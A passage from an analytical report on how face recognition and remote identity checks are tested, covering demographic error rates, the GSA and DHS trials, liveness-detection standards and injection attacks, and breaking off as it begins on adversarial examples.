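| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 83.0% |

The ratios between these FPIRs are imprecise. The 0.04% for White volunteers reflects about one false positive in about 1,600 searches, so one more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly. The 9.9% for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so its 95% interval is roughly 5% to 15%. Chance is still a poor explanation for the difference between White volunteers and the other two groups, because a difference this large would arise in fewer than one in 1,000 tests if their true rates were equal.

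Finding no false positives at 0.9 also leaves some uncertainty. If all 3,914 searches were independent, the rule of 3 would put the upper limit on the FPIR at about 0.08%. But each volunteer accounts for about ten searches, and if a volunteer's searches always gave the same result, the limit would be 0.75%. For the 60 Black women, the limits are about 0.5% and 5%. The true limits lie between these extremes.

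At a threshold of 0.9, the groups differed in missed matches instead. The software failed to return the right person in 13% of mated searches for Black volunteers, compared with 9% for White and 2% for Asian volunteers. A test that reported only false positives would have found no difference between groups at this threshold.

A false positive in a police search mainly affects the person in the database whom the software wrongly suggests. To estimate who these people would be, the National Physical Laboratory reweighted its non-mated searches to match arrest figures for England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, this reduced Black women's share of the top-ranked wrong candidates from 37% to 9%, because police arrest relatively few Black women. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

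In the reweighted results, Asian men still made up 27% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, although they accounted for about 7% of the arrests. White men made up 29% of these candidates and 69% of the arrests. Part of this imbalance may come from the artificial gallery, which contained equal numbers from each group. White men would probably account for more of the wrong candidates in a real police database that contained more of them.

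### The same laboratory's tests of Idemia, NEC and Corsight

Another algorithm did much better on the same pictures. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers software for the Home Office's planned Strategic Facial Matching service. The lowest mated score was 3,981 and the highest score in a non-mated search was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group.

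Differences between groups appeared only when the laboratory set thresholds outside this range. At a threshold of 2,212, for example, the overall FPIR was 2.0%, close to Cognitec's 2.7% at 0.8. The rates were 1.5% for White, 2.4% for Asian and 2.4% for Black volunteers, and none of the demographic differences was statistically significant. Idemia's algorithm therefore made fewer errors than Cognitec's at a well-chosen threshold and showed smaller differences between groups at a similar error rate.

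Statistical significance is a weak standard for fairness in a test of this size. At a threshold of 2,010, Idemia's FPIR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men, but the variation across ethnicity and sex was not significant. The laboratory treats a system as equitable if the groups do not differ, if any difference is not significant, or if the difference has no practical consequence. Under the second criterion, a system is more likely to pass if the tester recruits fewer volunteers. An auditor could avoid this by setting a maximum acceptable difference and requiring enough volunteers to rule out a larger one.

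The Metropolitan Police collected the volunteers' images in 2022 to test NEC's NeoFace algorithm. The laboratory later used the same method and data to test Corsight's Apollo 4, which compares faces in live video with a watchlist. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* summarises the results for watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 images. The laboratory considered thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, and found no significant demographic differences at 55 or 63.

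These live tests are not directly comparable with the Cognitec and Idemia searches of still photographs, because the watchlists are smaller and pose and lighting are harder to control in a moving crowd.

### Are the test images too good?

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, argue that such tests overstate accuracy in real use because the images are too clean, the galleries are too small and the people are not representative of those the systems scan.

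The objection about image quality applies strongly to the British tests of still photographs. The volunteers' faces measured about 200 pixels between the eyes, compared with an average of 38 in NIST's border photographs. Photographers retook blurred pictures and, when using a phone, pictures in which the volunteer's eyes were closed. Volunteers could wear sunglasses or hats in some pictures, and the lighting varied, but these images are still much easier to match than those of a distant face on a security camera. Idemia's clean separation between mated and non-mated scores might not hold for images from a security camera.

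NIST's images cover a wider range of quality, and the kiosk results show how much errors can increase. But Canmetin and colleagues point out that NIST's webcam pictures do not reproduce weather, crowds or movement in the street. They also note that some companies search hundreds of millions of faces, while NIST's largest police gallery holds 12 million. They criticise the British data for including too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12, even though live cameras also scan children.

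The closest the testers have come to a reply is Grother's "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, sharpness and other conditions within which face recognition can work. Grother says a search will succeed if the operator uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the gallery, the reference is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality problems are limited. Twins, attacks, covered faces and demographic differences remain exceptions.

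This reply defends the benchmark as a measurement under stated conditions, but it largely accepts the objection to using its results as a forecast. An operator needs to know how many of its own images meet those conditions. Grother and colleagues had already advised system owners in 2019 to test their algorithm on their own operational images. The National Physical Laboratory also says that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images.

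Poor images can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Pictures of two different people may score as similar because both lack detail, or because the software responds to something other than the face. Grother gives an example of a face only 32 by 24 pixels scoring highly against a stranger's, and shows the FMR rising as the head turns away from the camera. A threshold that keeps false matches rare among clear portraits may therefore be too low for security footage. Rejecting images outside the envelope would reduce these errors, but investigators would have no result for those images.

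The choice of images also affects a test's results. NIST (2021) removed some images from one test set, mostly profile views, faces on tattoos and T-shirts, and photographs on the wall behind the intended person, and miss rates fell for every algorithm. Removing tattoos makes sense when measuring how well software matches living faces, but a deployed camera may still pick them up, and people often turn sideways.

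### When the deployed system differs from the test

The deployed software may be much older than the version tested. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. With an NEC algorithm from 2014, one in 500 pairs of strangers would score as high, and with a Cogent algorithm from the same year, nearly half would. An operator who buys from a leading developer but keeps an old version may get much worse results than those in the current table. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports a smaller change within one product line, where the new version placed 178th in the visa-border test in January 2026 and its predecessor had placed 289th.

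The same version of an algorithm can give excellent results at one threshold and poor results at another. Idemia's algorithm made no errors on the British images at a threshold of 3,500. At 1,860, one in ten non-mated searches returned somebody, and at 8,640, one in ten mated searches failed to return the right person.

A larger gallery usually raises the FPIR. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's FPIR was 0.2% with about 180,000 images. If the simple formula for the FPIR held and the mix of people stayed the same, a gallery ten times as large would give an FPIR of about 2%, close to the 2.7% the laboratory measured at a threshold of 0.8. For Black women, the rate would rise from 1.2% to about 11%.

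A small gallery can still produce regular false alarms if many people pass the camera. Grother gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 people and an FMR of one in a million. About one in 2,000 visitors who are not on the list would trigger a false alarm, or five a day if 10,000 people visit daily. If the FMR were ten times as high for the casino's actual visitors, there would be about 50 false alarms a day.

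A different camera can change both the overall error rate and the differences between groups. NIST notes that a camera can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and that one at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. These problems cause false non-matches even if the algorithm worked equally well for everyone in a test on good portraits. Operators can fix some of them by moving the camera or changing the light.

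The age of the reference photograph also matters. The best algorithms recognise adults in police photographs taken 12 or more years apart about as well as in other police photographs, but teenagers' faces change faster. Grother describes a test in which a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm, searching ten years after enrolment, missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose reference photographs dated from their early teens. Other algorithms did much better. A service that accepts old identity photographs from young adults would need to test that group separately, because an average over all adults could hide most of these failures.

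## Trials of complete systems with volunteers

A test on stored photographs starts with usable pictures. In an online identity check, customers must take the pictures themselves, usually one of their driving licence and one of their face. Software must then find the portrait on the licence, check that the document is genuine and that the selfie shows a living person, and compare the two faces. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers go through these steps with real phones and documents, so glare on the plastic or a misread instruction counts as a failure of the system.

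In one of the two largest American trials, the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides the government's Login.gov service, tested whole products in people's homes. In the other, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests the components separately. The results are less informative about a complete check, but they show where the errors arise.

### Five identity checks in people's homes

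Between August 2023 and April 2024, the GSA recruited volunteers through community groups, social media and survey panels, and 3,991 of them completed its study. Each photographed an identity document and took a selfie with their own phone, without supervision. They did this once for each of five commercial products, in random order and without learning whether they had passed. Staff reviewed every transaction by hand to keep fraud out of the results. They also submitted known fraudulent transactions at random to check that no vendor had tuned its product to let people through.

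Fatima and colleagues analysed the results under invented product names:

| Product | Genuine users refused | Range in which a group counted as equal | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders (refused less) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin (refused more) |
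| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

The researchers compared groups by age, gender, ethnicity and skin tone. With so many groups, one or two will look different by chance, so the researchers redrew the set of volunteers 1,000 times and recorded how far the most variable group's rate moved in each redraw. They used a high percentile of these movements as the margin for every group.

As in the National Physical Laboratory's tests, small groups make it easier for a product to pass. Badger could refuse 22% of one group and 14% of people overall and still count as equitable. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 people, and its refusal rate was close to the upper limit for Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger. A product can also treat all groups equally and still perform poorly, as Hedgehog did.

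Fatima and colleagues did not report at which stage people were refused and left that question to later work. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* also lists it for further analysis, and a spokesperson promised a final report during 2025, according to Biometric Update. The matcher is unlikely to be the main cause of the refusals. When DHS tested similar products in 2023, the median false non-match rate (FNMR) between selfies and document portraits was around 0.2%, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. Even Marmot's refusal rate was about 50 times that.

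### Faces that the software does not find

A face detector can exclude people before the system compares any faces. *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of two camera kiosks for processing travellers, both already in limited use. The 624 volunteers stood in front of System A and then System B, and each kiosk had to take one acceptable photograph of each person. System A failed for two people (0.32%) and System B for 44 (7.05%).

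System B failed more often for some volunteers than for others. Cook and colleagues measured each volunteer's skin with a colour meter and fitted a regression model to separate the effects of skin, age, glasses and other factors. For someone of average age without glasses or a head covering, the estimated failure rate rose from 0.45% at the lightest skin in the sample to 8.03% at the darkest. Glasses or a head covering raised the estimated rate from 1.4% to about 9%. Measured skin lightness predicted failures better than self-reported race did.

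System B found faces with a Haar cascade, an older method that looks for simple patterns of light and dark. It comes with OpenCV, a free software library whose Python version developers download more than half a million times a day. To see whether this detector was to blame, the researchers ran three free detectors on the pictures from System A:

| Detector | Faces missed, kiosk pictures | Faces missed, enrolment portraits |
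|---|---|---|
| OpenCV Haar cascade | 8.36% | 0.32% |
| Dlib, another older detector | 4.02% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

The Haar cascade failed on System A's pictures about as often as System B had failed in the trial, and it too failed more often for people with darker skin. Its estimated failure rate rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest, although the higher figure has a standard error of eight percentage points. The neural network found every face in 622 pictures, which by the rule of 3 puts its true miss rate below about 0.5%. All three detectors received the same pictures, so the camera alone cannot explain the misses.

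A developer could easily have overlooked the problem, because the Haar cascade missed only two faces in the enrolment portraits, which staff had taken against a grey background with glasses and hats off. Testing the matcher alone would not have revealed it either.

### Matching selfies to licences

DHS ran its Remote Identity Validation Rally at a test site in Maryland in 2025 and early 2026. The Rally had separate tracks for matching selfies to documents, checking documents and detecting fake faces. It followed the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, a similar series of tests in 2023 and 2024.

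For the selfie track, DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, genuine licences and three phone models. It set a minimum for each measure, which it calls a threshold (a pass mark, not a similarity score), and a stricter goal. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, a press release from a participant, lists them:

| Measure | Pass mark | Goal |
|---|---|---|
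| Selfies the software cannot process | 5% | 1% |
| Document images the software cannot process | 5% | 1% |
| FNMR | 5% | 1% |
| FMR | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that five systems met all the goals and ten met all the pass marks. Three had an FNMR above 50%, which Yevgeniy Sirotin, one of the testers, said might come from configuration or image processing. The selfies caused little trouble, but some systems failed at an earlier step, finding and cropping the portrait on the licence. This step had caused 55% of the errors in the Demonstration, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

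For the extraction and FNMR measures, DHS used each system's worst combination of phone and issuing state. This is sensible because an average would hide a product that fails on one common phone, but it leaves few tests for each figure. Paravision's worst result for documents was one failure in 298 tests. Even zero failures in 298 would only just support a true rate of 1% or less under the rule of 3, so a system that met the goal might still miss it in a larger test.

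For the median system, the FMR was about 11 times higher when the two people were similar in age, sex and race than when DHS paired them at random. At that ratio, a system with an FMR of one in 10,000 for random pairs would accept about one in 900 similar impostors. Only three of the 16 systems kept the FMR for similar pairs below 0.01%, and Paravision's was the only one that also met every other goal. Shufti, which met the ordinary goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons between similar people, or 0.02%.

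Even the rate for similar impostors may be lower than the rate for people using borrowed licences, because the testers paired people by broad categories and someone who borrows a sister's licence resembles its owner much more closely.

Many systems also missed their target FMR. In the Demonstration, DHS checked 14 systems with a target of one in 10,000. With random impostors, four had an FMR at least three times the target, and five had an FMR no more than a third of it. With similar impostors, ten were too permissive and only two fell within the expected range. Sirotin suggested aiming for an FMR ten times lower when only random pairs are available for calibration.

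### Genuine and counterfeit licences

Document checks did much worse than face matching. In this track, DHS gave the software smartphone images of genuine and counterfeit documents (Singal, 2026, *Inside DHS’s RIVR*). The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), an industry specification, defines the two main error rates. The document false accept rate is the share of fraudulent documents that the system confirms as genuine, and the document false reject rate is the share of genuine documents that it rejects.

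Of the seven systems, four refused too many genuine documents to meet the pass mark and five accepted too many fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only Microblink's system met both pass marks, refusing 3.15% of genuine documents and accepting 0.88% of fakes, as Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports. Incode's system refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fakes. An unnamed system refused more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine document.

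It is unclear how widely these rates apply. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* reports that the test used more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. The difference matters because DHS had found in the Demonstration that both the issuing state and the phone affected the results.

DHS did not publish detailed document results from the Demonstration. Arun Vemury, who directs the department's biometric technology centre, said the error rates were so large that publishing the details might help criminals, according to Nextgov's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025). Part of the difficulty is that states do not necessarily design the security features of plastic cards for inspection through a phone camera.

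A weak document check can let a fraudster through even if the face matcher is good. Suppose he orders a counterfeit licence with the victim's name and his own photograph. His selfie matches the portrait because both show him, and he passes the liveness check because he is a living person. Only the document check can stop him, unless the operator compares the details or the portrait with the issuing authority's records. Fatima and colleagues recommend such a comparison where the authority offers it.

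### How the failures compound

If a check has several stages and stage i refuses a share rᵢ of genuine users, independently of the other stages, the share refused overall is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ).

Consider a product that only just meets DHS's standards. The Rally's pass mark is 5% for unusable document images, unusable selfies, false non-matches and, in the liveness track, genuine users mistaken for fakes. For the document check, take 10%, the upper limit that DHS recommended after the Demonstration. Of 1,000 genuine customers, the following number would remain after each stage:

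| Stage | Refused at this stage | Customers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Find the portrait on the document | 5% | 950 |
| Check that the document is genuine | 10% | 855 |
| Process the selfie | 5% | 812 |
| Check liveness | 5% | 772 |
| Compare the faces | 5% | 733 |

The product meets every standard but refuses 27% of its genuine customers on a single attempt. The face matcher causes only about one in seven of these refusals, so a perfect matcher would still leave 23% of customers refused. If each stage refused only 1% of genuine customers, the total would be 4.9%.

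The stages are not independent, just as repeated login attempts are not. The total failure rate could be anywhere from 10%, the rate of the worst stage, if the same people would fail every stage, to 30%, the sum of the rates, if nobody would fail more than one. Only a trial that takes the same people through the whole check can measure where in this range a product falls.

DHS made a similar calculation for real products, covering 3,024 combinations of a document check, a face matcher and a liveness check. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) summarises the results. The median combination accepted 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. Vemury told Nextgov that only 5% of the combinations let genuine users through at least 90% of the time. SAIC's staff work on these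 tests and the company sells testing services, so it has an interest in the conclusion that buyers need more testing.

These refusal rates are for 3,024 combinations of components that DHS tested in separate trials, not for products on the market. Some of the combinations are so poor that no competent buyer would choose them. In the GSA study, where vendors had assembled the components themselves, four of the five products accepted about 84% to 90% of genuine users. The more useful finding is that good combinations were rare, so a buyer who picks components without testing them together is unlikely to end up with one.

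Extra stages turn away genuine customers more reliably than they stop impostors, because a customer has to pass every stage, while an attacker can choose a method that some stages won't detect. A man whose counterfeit licence carries his own photo can pass the face matcher, and a woman who uses her sister's real licence can pass the document check. Multiplying the stages' false accept rates would therefore make the product look far more secure than it is.

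### Good light, willing users and unnamed products

Most volunteers in these trials had better conditions than a customer in a dark room at home. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured how much such conditions affect nine commercial liveness systems. They used pictures of 634 paid volunteers, taken with three phones in September 2024. In one setting, a staff member guided the volunteer in bright office light. In another, a staff member did so in near darkness, at no more than 20 lux. In the third, the volunteer followed on-screen instructions in good light without staff help, and an app took the picture automatically.

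The vendors had set their systems to mistake about 1% of genuine users for fakes. Howard and colleagues found that seven of the nine systems kept this error below 3% on all three phones with staff and office light, four did with the automatic app, and one did in low light. One system made no errors in office light but, in low light, rejected 66% of the volunteers on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

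The automatic app's result does not isolate the effect of removing the staff member, because the light was also warmer and the app cropped the pictures differently. But a real login involves all these changes at once. Most of these systems would have passed a trial with helpful staff and good lamps, and an operator who relied on that trial would have learned of the problem from its customers.

The GSA study avoided this weakness by letting people use their own phones at home, but it counted only those who finished with all five products. Fatima and colleagues note that the people who gave up may have been less comfortable with the technology, so the true refusal rates may be higher. People also needed a suitable phone and an identity document to take part. The volunteers had nothing at stake, whereas a person whose benefits depend on the result may try harder, or may panic and take worse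 pictures.

The study did not report how often the products accepted fraud, so its results do not show whether Marmot refused fewer people because it was better or because it was more lenient. DHS measured both kinds of error, but in the Demonstration it ran the vendors' matching software offline on pictures it had already collected. The results therefore do not reflect the effect of the instructions and camera guidance in each vendor's own app.

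Both trials are less useful because the vendors are anonymous. A buyer cannot find out which company sells Hedgehog. *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* (Mobile ID World) reports that four of the five vendors that met all the goals in the Rally's selfie track have identified themselves. Vendors with poor results have little reason to do so. Vendors can also choose which results to advertise. Incode met all the goals in the selfie track and two in the document track, but its document check accepted nearly one fake in seven. The second round of the Rally is to use harder data. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that DHS plans to name the vendors in the third round.

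Even named results from the selfie track would not show how well the systems resist deliberate impersonation, because the impostors were ordinary volunteers who were not trying to pass as anyone else. DHS staged attempts to deceive the camera only in the separate liveness track.

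## Tests with fake faces and injected video

Even an excellent face matcher will accept a good photograph of the customer, because the photograph looks like her. The liveness check, or presentation attack detection (PAD), is meant to reject it. Laboratories test PAD by making fakes and holding them up to the camera, and vendors often advertise the result as a 0% error rate. That rate applies only to the fakes the laboratory made, and is often based on a modest number of attempts with each kind.

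### How a laboratory tests a liveness check

The international standard for these tests is ISO's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023). It groups fakes made the same way into species. Paper masks of ten different people could form one species, and silicone masks of the same people another. The tester presents many fakes of each species to the system, has genuine users try it, and calculates two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one species that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users' attempts that the system flags as fakes.

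As with the two matching errors, a stricter setting lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER, so a buyer needs both figures.

Neither rate covers the face matcher. To get into an account, a fake must pass the liveness check and also match the customer's reference, and a crude mask may pass only the liveness check. Tests of full systems therefore report the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is the share of attacks that pass both.

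Vendors often advertise a "level" of the ISO standard, but the standard has none. As VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* points out, the levels belong to the American laboratory iBeta, which grades fakes by the time, skill, equipment and money they require. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) describes its tests of liveness checks as follows:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fakes | Photographs, paper masks, short videos on a screen | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation |
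| Cost of materials per species | Up to $30 | Up to $300 |
| Species | 6 | 5 |
| Attacks | 900 | 750 |
| Successful attacks allowed | 0% | 1% |

In 2022, the FIDO Alliance's certification allowed up to 15% of attacks to succeed at its lower level and 7% at its higher one. A system that accepted one fake in ten could therefore pass FIDO's lower level and fail iBeta's. Unlike the ISO tests, FIDO's also measured how often a system rejected genuine users or mistook one for another.

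A letter by Borgstrom (2025), iBeta's director of biometrics, describes a Level 1 test of an Iris ID camera device. The tester alternated one genuine attempt with three attacks, up to a limit of eight hours or 150 attacks and 50 genuine attempts for each type of attack. None of the 900 attacks succeeded, so the APCER was 0%. The letter refers to the final report for the BPCER, so a buyer who sees only the letter cannot tell how many genuine users the device would reject.

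### Why the worst result matters more than the average

ISO compares two imaginary systems that each face ten species of fake, with 100 attacks per species. System 1 stops every attack with nine of the species and none with the tenth. System 2 stops 85% of attacks with every species. System 1 accepts fewer attacks on average (10%, against 15% for System 2), but an attacker who learns about the tenth species can defeat System 1 every time.

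For this reason, the standard defines the APCER separately for each species. For a group of fakes that take similar effort, the tester reports the APCER of the most successful species. ISO adds that System 1 would be the better choice if the operator could keep people from using the tenth species. A guard at an airport gate might do this for masks, but no guard watches a customer at home.

The worst result partly reflects bad luck. Suppose a system accepts 2% of attacks with each of ten species, and the tester makes 50 independent attempts with each. In about 95% of such tests, the system would accept 4% or more of the attempts with at least one species. A laboratory that tries more species will therefore tend to report a worse figure for the same product. A single worst figure also doesn't show whether the successful fake was a cheap printout or an expensive mask, so a buyer should ask for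 the worst result at each level of cost.

### The Rally's liveness track

The liveness track of the DHS Rally tested six active and 12 passive systems. The active systems ran their own capture process with live volunteers. Many active systems ask the user to move their head or follow prompts. The passive systems analysed pictures that DHS had already taken. According to Paravision (2026), the track involved 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of fake. Class A consisted of printouts and screen replays, class B of fakes such as masks and cut-out photographs, and class C of fakes that needed special hardware or cost more to make.

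Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives the number of systems that met the pass marks:

| | Active systems (of 6) | Passive systems (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the BPCER pass mark of 5% | 2 | 8 |
| Met the APCER pass mark | 3 | 1 |
| Met every pass mark | 1 | 1 |

Most passive systems let genuine users through but also accepted too many fakes. The active systems did better against fakes and worse with genuine users. Several vendors have revealed which results are theirs:

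| System | Type | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Incode | Passive | About 14% | 5% or less |

The figure for Incode follows from two press statements. Paravision reports that the next-best passive system had an APCER eight times its own, and Incode says that it came second among the passive systems, so the other ten must have done at least as badly. Incode also explains that DHS published only the APCER for the most successful kind of fake in a system's worst class. Incode's system may have stopped nearly all the other fakes, but an attacker would have no reason to use those.

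Cheaper fakes sometimes succeeded where expensive ones failed. Identy.io's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), reports that several systems remained vulnerable to class A fakes. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's active system stopped every class A and B fake, while its passive system stopped every class C fake but missed the APCER pass mark. The passive system must therefore have accepted some of the cheaper class A or B fakes. The active system must have accepted at least one class C fake, since only Identy.io's system stopped everything.

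Paravision presents its result as proof that passive checks can now match active ones. Its error rates support this for its own product, but not for passive systems in general, since the other 11 missed the APCER pass mark. Its claim to be about ten times faster than the best active system is weaker, because it compares the 2.3 seconds its software took to process a picture with the 23 seconds a volunteer took to complete the whole active check.

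### Comparison with the previous round

The earlier Demonstration included six active and 15 passive systems. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that two of each type stopped every attack, compared with one system in the Rally. The active systems' BPCERs ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, so none met the limit, which was then 3%. The Rally raised the limit to 5%, which partly explains the change from no passes to two.

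DHS tested each active system on iOS and Android, a total of 12 combinations. Ten met the APCER limit for class A fakes, but only six did for classes B and C. The median system accepted 2% of screen and print attacks and the worst accepted 88%, according to Biometric Update. The active systems wrongly flagged 20% of users aged 46 or over, compared with 9% of younger adults.

Individual vendors' results moved in both directions. Idemia went from stopping every attack to an APCER of 3.3%. Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T’s liveness detection demo* reports that Paravision's APCER fell from 3.3% to 1.7%. These changes are weak evidence of progress or decline, because a rate for one kind of fake can depend on very few successful attacks. With 60 attempts, for example, 3.3% would be two successful attacks and 1.7% would be one. Different fakes or a more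 skilled tester could also change the result.

### What zero successes in 150 attempts proves

The Iris ID test had no successes in 150 attempts with each species. If the attempts were independent, the rule of 3 puts the highest plausible APCER for a species at 3/150, or 2%. The NIST guidelines allow up to ten failed attempts in a row when a system has an adequate liveness check. An attacker with a 2% chance per attempt would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of getting past the liveness check at least once in ten attempts.

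The attempts were probably not independent. iBeta's guide lists ten subjects for a test of this size, which means about 15 attacks per species with each person's likeness. If success depended entirely on whose face the fake showed, the 150 attempts would count as only ten independent ones, and the upper limit would be 26%. The true limit is between 2% and 26%.

More attempts would narrow this range, but only for the six species of fake that the laboratory used. ISO notes that tens of thousands of species are possible for fingerprints alone, and that error rates for one set of fakes may not hold for another. Rates may also differ between laboratories, because a tester's skill affects the result. In early 2026, two to three months after its Rally result, Incode passed iBeta's hardest test, Level 3, with an APCER of 0%. The company attributes this to software improvements, but the two tests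 also used different fakes and testers, so the figures alone cannot show how much the product improved.

As with matching tests, a pass covers only the tested configuration, which for Iris ID was version 2.4.2 of the software on one device. Operators may later change the settings. Howard and colleagues estimated that low light roughly quadrupled the odds of flagging a genuine user, so an operator may get complaints from customers in dark rooms and loosen the check for everyone. The check will then accept more fakes, even in good light.

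The laboratories agree that attackers keep improving, and they respond with harder tests. In *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article in Biometric Update, iBeta's staff describe Level 3, which adds custom-made, hyper-realistic masks and lighting arranged to help the attacker. In the same article, Borgstrom says companies should keep testing and retraining their own systems. iBeta chooses the attacks itself, so a vendor cannot ask for easy ones. It also forbids clients to call a product ISO-certified.

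This is a reasonable defence of the tests as a minimum standard. A product that fails Level 1 accepts fakes that cost less than $30, and a buyer should know that. But the harder levels also cover a limited set of fakes, and vendors can try again after failing. iBeta allows two retries in the preparatory phase and one in the test itself. Suppose a system accepts 1% of attacks with one species of fake and stops all the others. If the attempts are independent, it has a 22% chance of stopping all 150 attempts with that species, and a 39% chance of doing so at least once if the vendor retries once without improving it.

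### Video that bypasses the camera

In an injection attack, someone replaces the camera's output with another picture or video before the software extracts the facial features. The attacker shows the camera nothing, so a liveness check has no paper edge, screen glare or mask to find. ISO's framework lists nine points where someone could attack a biometric system. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the ISO tests described above cover only one of them, the presentation to the camera. Those tests therefore don't show whether an app would detect injected video.

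Better PAD can make injection more attractive to attackers. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs explains that the best liveness checks easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Injection is also easier to repeat. Someone has to hold up each mask or photograph, but experts from the European Association for Biometrics warn in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* that an attacker who has found a way to feed in false data can do so many times.

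A system can be protected by checking where the data came from or by looking for signs that the picture is artificial. The European specification for testing such defences, CEN/TS 18099, appeared in November 2024. Testers rate each attack by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it needs and how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometric data. These ratings determine the level of the test. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), another sponsored article, describes the tests that iBeta began offering in June 2026. In it, David Yambay of iBeta says that an attack's rating can fall as technology makes the attack easier, so some attacks may later move from a higher level of the test to a lower one.

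iBeta counts an attack as stopped whichever part of the system stops it. This makes sense for a finished product, since an attacker has to defeat all of it. But a buyer who puts the same injection detector into another app cannot assume the same result, because the original app may have stopped some of the attacks.

The European specification is provisional. It is initially valid for three years, and after two years the national standards bodies comment on whether to make it a full standard. Yambay calls it a stopgap until ISO publishes its own standard, ISO/IEC 25456, which iBeta expects in 2027. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists ISO/IEC 25456 as a working draft. A separate standard for testing deepfake detection is in preparation, according to ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*.

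European rules already require injection testing in some cases. Qualified trust service providers, which provide legally recognised electronic signatures and similar services, have until the end of 2026 to meet testing rules that cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the accuracy of the face matcher (Singal, 2026, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*). More laboratories now offer suitable tests (Mayhew, 2026, *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*). In October, Idemia's product blocked every attack in a test by the laboratory BixeLab. Few vendors had confirmed by then that they met an injection standard (Burt, 2026, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*).

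## Adversarial examples and the search for realistic failures

Laboratories choose their masks and injected videos by hand, but researchers can also have software search for pictures that a face matcher gets wrong. Researchers call an input an adversarial example if an optimisation procedure has altered it so that a model gives the wrong answer. Such a search can find changes that people barely notice but that make a matcher reject a clear photograph of the right person. It doesn't show how often the matcher rejects customers in ordinary use. Finding the errors that affect the most customers requires a different search and different test material.

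### The smallest change and the most common error

Let x be a login picture, r the customer's reference, s(x, r) their similarity score and t the threshold. If a genuine customer's picture matches, the smallest change that would get her rejected is the solution to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to s(x + δ, r) < t,

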